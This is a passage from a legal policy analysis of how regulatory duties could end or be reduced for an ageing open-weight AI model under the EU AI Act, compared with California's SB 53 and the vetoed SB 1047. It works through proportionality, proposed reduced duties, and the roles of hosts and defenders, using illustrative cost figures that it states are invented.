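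The Commission could reduce this advantage by looking beyond the number of registered users and asking for a proper handover of documents before it ends a designation. The Act does not expressly let the Commission make this a condition, but it can request the documents under Article 91 while the model still has systemic-risk status.

If a company could qualify for lighter duties merely by giving up control of a model, it would have a reason to publish the weights on the first day. The lighter duties should therefore begin only when an open model has fallen behind the frontier, and the full duties should apply until then.

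### Proportionality

EU courts ask whether a measure can achieve its aim, whether a less burdensome measure would work as well, and whether the burden is excessive in relation to the benefit. M's provider could challenge particular duties on these grounds even while M keeps its status.

A channel for incident reports would probably pass, because it costs little to run and can produce information nobody else has. Yearly state-of-the-art evaluations of a ten-year-old model would be harder to defend if outside laboratories could run the same evaluations on their own copies. A duty to eliminate the risk from copies the provider cannot reach would fail the first test.

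The courts would not necessarily strike down permanent status if the Parliament and the Council enacted it. They give the legislature wide discretion in technical and complex fields and usually intervene only when a measure is manifestly inappropriate. They might well uphold a permanent duty to keep records and answer questions. The Commission has less freedom, because it must apply the Act as it stands, including the criteria in Annex XIII, and give reasons for each decision.

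The European Union's Digital Omnibus of 2026 bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. In Recital 14, the EU accepts that the bans restrict freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. It defends them as proportionate partly because providers of systems not intended for such material need only take "reasonable and adequate" measures.

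Under Recital 12, those measures depend on how much control the provider has. A provider that retains "effective control", such as through a web interface, may have to monitor and report misuse. If people get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for that system and how it was released, including through "open-source releases". These recitals concern AI systems, not the models in them, and they do not alter Article 55. But they show that EU legislators can set different expectations for providers that keep control and those that have given it up.

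### California's company-based law

California lawmakers have avoided part of the exit problem by attaching duties to companies. SB 53, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to "frontier developers". *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, describes these as developers that have trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Frontier developers with annual gross revenues above $500 million have additional obligations.

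California's duties centre on openness about the company's conduct. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists written governance frameworks and reports of safety incidents among them. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that a frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a frontier model. Even the definition of catastrophic risk in California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) begins with a "foreseeable and material risk" arising from what a frontier developer does, whereas the EU definition begins with the capabilities of models.

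Under this approach, an old model has no separate status to lose. A company with ten published models can maintain one governance framework for all of them, so an ageing model adds little to its costs. The company can shed its additional obligations if its revenue falls, much as a bank can leave stricter rules by shrinking. A bank becomes less dangerous as it shrinks, but if the company's revenue dropped from $600 million to $400 million, it would no longer count as large even though every copy of its weights remained as capable and as dangerous as before.

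It is harder to stop being a frontier developer. The definition covers anyone who "trained" a frontier model, so on a literal reading a company that did so once remains a frontier developer for as long as the definition stays the same. Latham & Watkins note that the California Department of Technology must assess every year whether the definitions still reflect the state of technology. Goodwin describes the result as recommendations to the legislature, so the department cannot raise the threshold by itself, whereas the European Commission can amend the EU threshold by delegated act.

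A company-based law also does little about a model whose developer has dissolved, and a small organisation could publish a powerful model without the obligations that apply only to large developers.

### The control limit in SB 1047

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, dealt more directly with copies outside the developer's control, but it never became law. The governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024 (CalMatters, *SB 1047*, 2024).

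The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required that, before training a covered model, a developer be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training, as well as the covered model and all its derivatives where they were "controlled by a developer". The bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, but the developer did not have to be able to shut down a copy on someone else's computer, because it did not control that copy.

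The definitions did not explain what counted as control. This could have caused a dispute over a copy that a hosting company ran under a contract with the developer, but no court will settle the question because the bill was vetoed.

Under the bill, the developer did not have to shut down copies outside its control after release, but it had to consider them before deciding to publish the model. It had to test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and describe how its tests dealt with later modifications. The bill counted removing safeguards and connecting the model to new tools as such modifications. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not make the model publicly available.

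SB 1047 also required the developer to review its safety protocol every year and to keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model was available for commercial or public use, plus five years. For published weights, that period might have had no clear end because other people can keep offering copies. The extra five years are still a useful idea because they would have kept the protocol on record after the model went out of use.

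| Law | What the duties attach to | What limits or ends them |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, systemic-risk rules | A model, through its provider | The model loses its status. |
| SB 53 | The company that trained a frontier model | Lower revenue ends the additional obligations, and the legislature can change the definitions. |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer of a covered model | The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled. |
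| Digital Omnibus, ban on certain sexual images | The provider or deployer of an AI system | A provider's corrective measures must be reasonable for the way it released the system. |

### Reduced duties for an old open model

Reduced duties could follow the same division, with full responsibility before release and a narrower set of tasks once a published model has aged. The table shows how this might work for M after it falls behind the most advanced models. The scheme is a reconstruction and is not part of any current law.

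| Subject | What M's provider would still do | What it could stop doing |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Give the AI Office a complete set and keep its own for ten years | Revising them whenever outside use changes |
| Questions | Answer the AI Office within 30 days | Writing routine reports |
| Incidents | Keep a working contact address and pass on serious reports | Updating every report until somebody has removed the risk |
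| Warnings | Tell hosts and known users about a serious new danger | Trying to correct copies it cannot reach |
| Testing | Test M again after a defined event | Repeating full evaluations on a schedule |

The AI Office might ask for a new test if someone publishes a modified version of M with much greater dangerous abilities, if police find that M contributed to a major attack, or if a new tool greatly improves what people can do with models like M.

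Reduced duties could work better than either keeping or ending all the duties, as the earlier calculation shows. Ending everything saved €5 million but created an expected loss of €7 million, mostly because the information disappeared. Suppose the reduced duties cost €0.5 million, lowering the saving to €4.5 million, but cut *R* from €60 million to €10 million. The expected loss is then 0.1 × (10 + 10) = €2 million, and society is €2.5 million better off than if M kept its full status. This result depends on invented figures, and nobody has published real ones. If the records had little value, ordinary exit would be better because it is cheaper.

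The reduced duties would also need an end date. The Commission could review them every two years, and they would lapse unless it gave reasons for renewing them. If renewal were automatic, an overworked office might never get round to ending them, and the provider's status would in effect be permanent.

### What hosts and defenders would do

Others would have to do much of the work that a provider can no longer do. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones, where risk is broadly acceptable, tolerable with extra measures, or unacceptable. A red-zone model stays unreleased until its developer has evaluated it again. If a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, they write, mitigation "must shift to ecosystem-level responses".

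They suggest several such responses. Hosting sites and companies that deploy models can check who their customers are and watch for misuse. Researchers can monitor the modified versions that people upload, and companies can share warnings about incidents. A closed provider that sees criminals trying a new technique on its service can also alert others that the technique may work on an open model.

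None of this requires M to have systemic-risk status. Casper and colleagues list incident reporting, customer checks and the removal of hazardous models among the non-technical ways to manage open-weight risk. Defenders also do not need the provider's permission to use M. A national cybersecurity agency can download it, use it to look for flaws in hospital software, and warn the hospitals about them.

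But the red-zone rule does not specify who must act or what happens if they refuse. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that responsibility for harmful modifications remains unsettled. They also point out that restrictions on an original model often disappear when people upload modified versions. A host that removes M may therefore miss hundreds of its descendants.

Legislators would have to give hosts clearer duties to make this dependable. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to provide a way to report illegal content, but a model's weights are not illegal just because the model presents systemic risk. A narrower rule could require large hosts to display the AI Office's warnings, keep a contact for urgent requests, and respond with reasons when the Office asks them to remove a particular file. Such a rule would probably not cover small volunteer sites, and foreign ones could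 ignore it.

### What would need a change in the law

The Commission could introduce part of this scheme without new legislation. While M is still designated, it could explain in its guidelines that a provider of an old open model can meet Article 55 mainly through records, an incident channel, warnings and occasional tests. The Code of Practice could set out the details for its signatories. This would lighten the provider's burden, although Article 55 would still require it to evaluate the model and mitigate its risks.

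Once M lost its status, the Commission could not use Article 55 to require even the reduced duties. The Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to create binding duties for former systemic-risk models.
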